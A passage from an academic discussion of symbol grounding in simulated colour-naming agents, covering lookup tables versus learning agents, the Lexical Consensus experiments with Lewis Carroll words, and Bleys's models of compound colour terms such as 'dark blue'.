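Agents in the standard colour game largely avoid the puzzle because their program compares all three colour values at once, which rules out B's interpretation. Quine's linguist can only watch and ask, but the experimenter can also read an agent's prototypes and calculate how it would respond to "pelora" in any scene.

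Human languages have had colour words for brightness as well as for hue. Bleys notes that "yellow" meant something like "to shine" in Old English and came to refer to a hue in Middle English. He also built a model in which a population has to agree whether to use its colour words for brightness or for hue. The model reproduces shifts in meaning like those that historians of language have described.

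### A table that gives the same answers

Suppose somebody records a trained hearer's response to every situation in a table. With six fixed colours and three objects in a scene, there are 20 possible scenes with three possible topics each, so the table needs only 60 entries. If each colour could instead be any combination of three camera readings between 0 and 255, the table would need to cover about 8 × 10²⁰ scenes. Nobody could write out a table that large, but in principle it would match the hearer's choices exactly.

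The words in the table pick out the right objects, so they have meaning in the first sense but not the second, because the table never formed a category. Taddeo and Floridi make the same distinction when they write that a successful lookup table would not solve the symbol grounding problem. They require the agent to work out the meanings for itself.

The contrast with a lookup table is less sharp than it seems, because every colour naming agent also contains a table, which links words to categories. But if an agent's partners start calling red things "muzazu" instead of "zuvoba", the agent will learn the new word, while a fixed table will keep giving the old answers. Somebody could add an entry to the fixed table for every possible history of games, but they would first have to work out how a learning agent would respond to each.

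A test that includes learning is therefore harder to pass with a lookup table than one that only measures success with a finished vocabulary. It still doesn't measure understanding, because Searle's rule book could include rules for learning new characters, and the person following them would understand no more Chinese than before.

### Words that come from people

*Lexical Consensus* uses an approach that Steels thinks cannot solve the problem. The experimenter supplies nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", and chooses the pictures that go with them. A pretrained vision network turns each picture into a list of numbers. The simplest agent averages the lists for each word's examples into a prototype, then gives a new picture the word whose prototype is closest, much as a colour naming agent does.

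The meanings come from people by Steels's standard, and Taddeo and Floridi's condition would also rule out the supplied labels. But the study aims to find out which meanings an agent can learn, given how it already sees. Agents learned a word most easily when it covered a single kind of thing. They also did well with words that covered two similar-looking kinds, but their accuracy fell almost to chance when a word covered two very different kinds.

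A further experiment used pairs of kinds that looked alike but were not closely related in meaning, or the reverse. Visual distance explained about 24.5 per cent of the remaining variation in accuracy, while relatedness in meaning explained 0.2 per cent. Perception limits which categories these agents' words can attach to, even before they communicate. The L\*a\*b\* space limits colour agents in a similar way.

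The study also tests each word in both directions, by having agents name pictures and find pictures that fit a given word. Agents that remembered individual examples were better at finding pictures than agents that stored only an average, especially when a word covered two similar but distinct kinds. Naming things and knowing what a word covers are therefore partly separate abilities, and a single success rate can hide the difference.

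When several agents learned together, they came to share a vocabulary, but agreeing on words barely changed their internal representations. In Steels and Belpaeme's simulations, by contrast, the games made agents' categories much more alike. The new result is weak evidence against shared words influencing representations, because the vision network was frozen throughout, so learning the words could do little to change how the agents saw.

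### New tasks and new combinations

If the agents' words mean more than the right move in one game, the agents should be able to use them in other tasks. A robot that has learned "fusemo" by pointing at monsters could be asked to fetch a "fusemo" brick from another room, where the speaker can't see the objects and nobody can point. The robot Shakey could do something similar, but its programmers supplied the words and their meanings. Success with an invented word would show that the category is useful outside the game in which it formed.

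Combination matters even more for Harnad's objection, and colour offers plenty of it, since people seldom make do with a single term (for about 15 per cent of samples, according to Bleys). He models four ways of describing a colour:

- a basic term, as in "blue";
- a graded term, as in "greenish", which indicates how well the colour fits a category;
- a combination of two categories, as in "blue-green";
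- a modified term, as in "dark blue".

For "dark blue", an agent first categorises the objects by colour. It then applies its categories for "dark" and "light", which it has to adapt to blue because a dark yellow can be lighter than a light blue. The agent needs few new abilities for this, since Bleys builds the more complicated descriptions by extending the basic one and reusing its parts. An agent that knows "dark", "blue" and the rule for combining them can interpret "dark blue" without having heard it before, which would not be possible with a plain list of names.

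Bleys had populations of agents invent and coordinate their own terms only for the basic and graded descriptions. He tested the other two kinds of description with ready-made colour systems. In separate experiments, agents invented grammatical rules for combining words, some of which could apply repeatedly to build longer expressions.

These descriptions go beyond an inert taxonomy, but the agents use them to pick out an object they can both see, and don't yet teach anyone a new category. Taddeo and Floridi describe simulations by Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad that come closer, in which neural networks acquired new symbols by combining ones they had already grounded. Taddeo and Floridi think these simulations have the same faults as Harnad's original proposal, because the first symbols still depend on meanings from outside.

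A colour game could try the same thing with words the agents invented themselves. Suppose they already have "fusemo" for green and "nikasu" for dark, and one agent tells another that "bolima" means "nikasu fusemo". If the second agent then picks a dark green brick on hearing "bolima" for the first time in a game, it has learned a category from words alone, as Harnad's reader learned about zebras.
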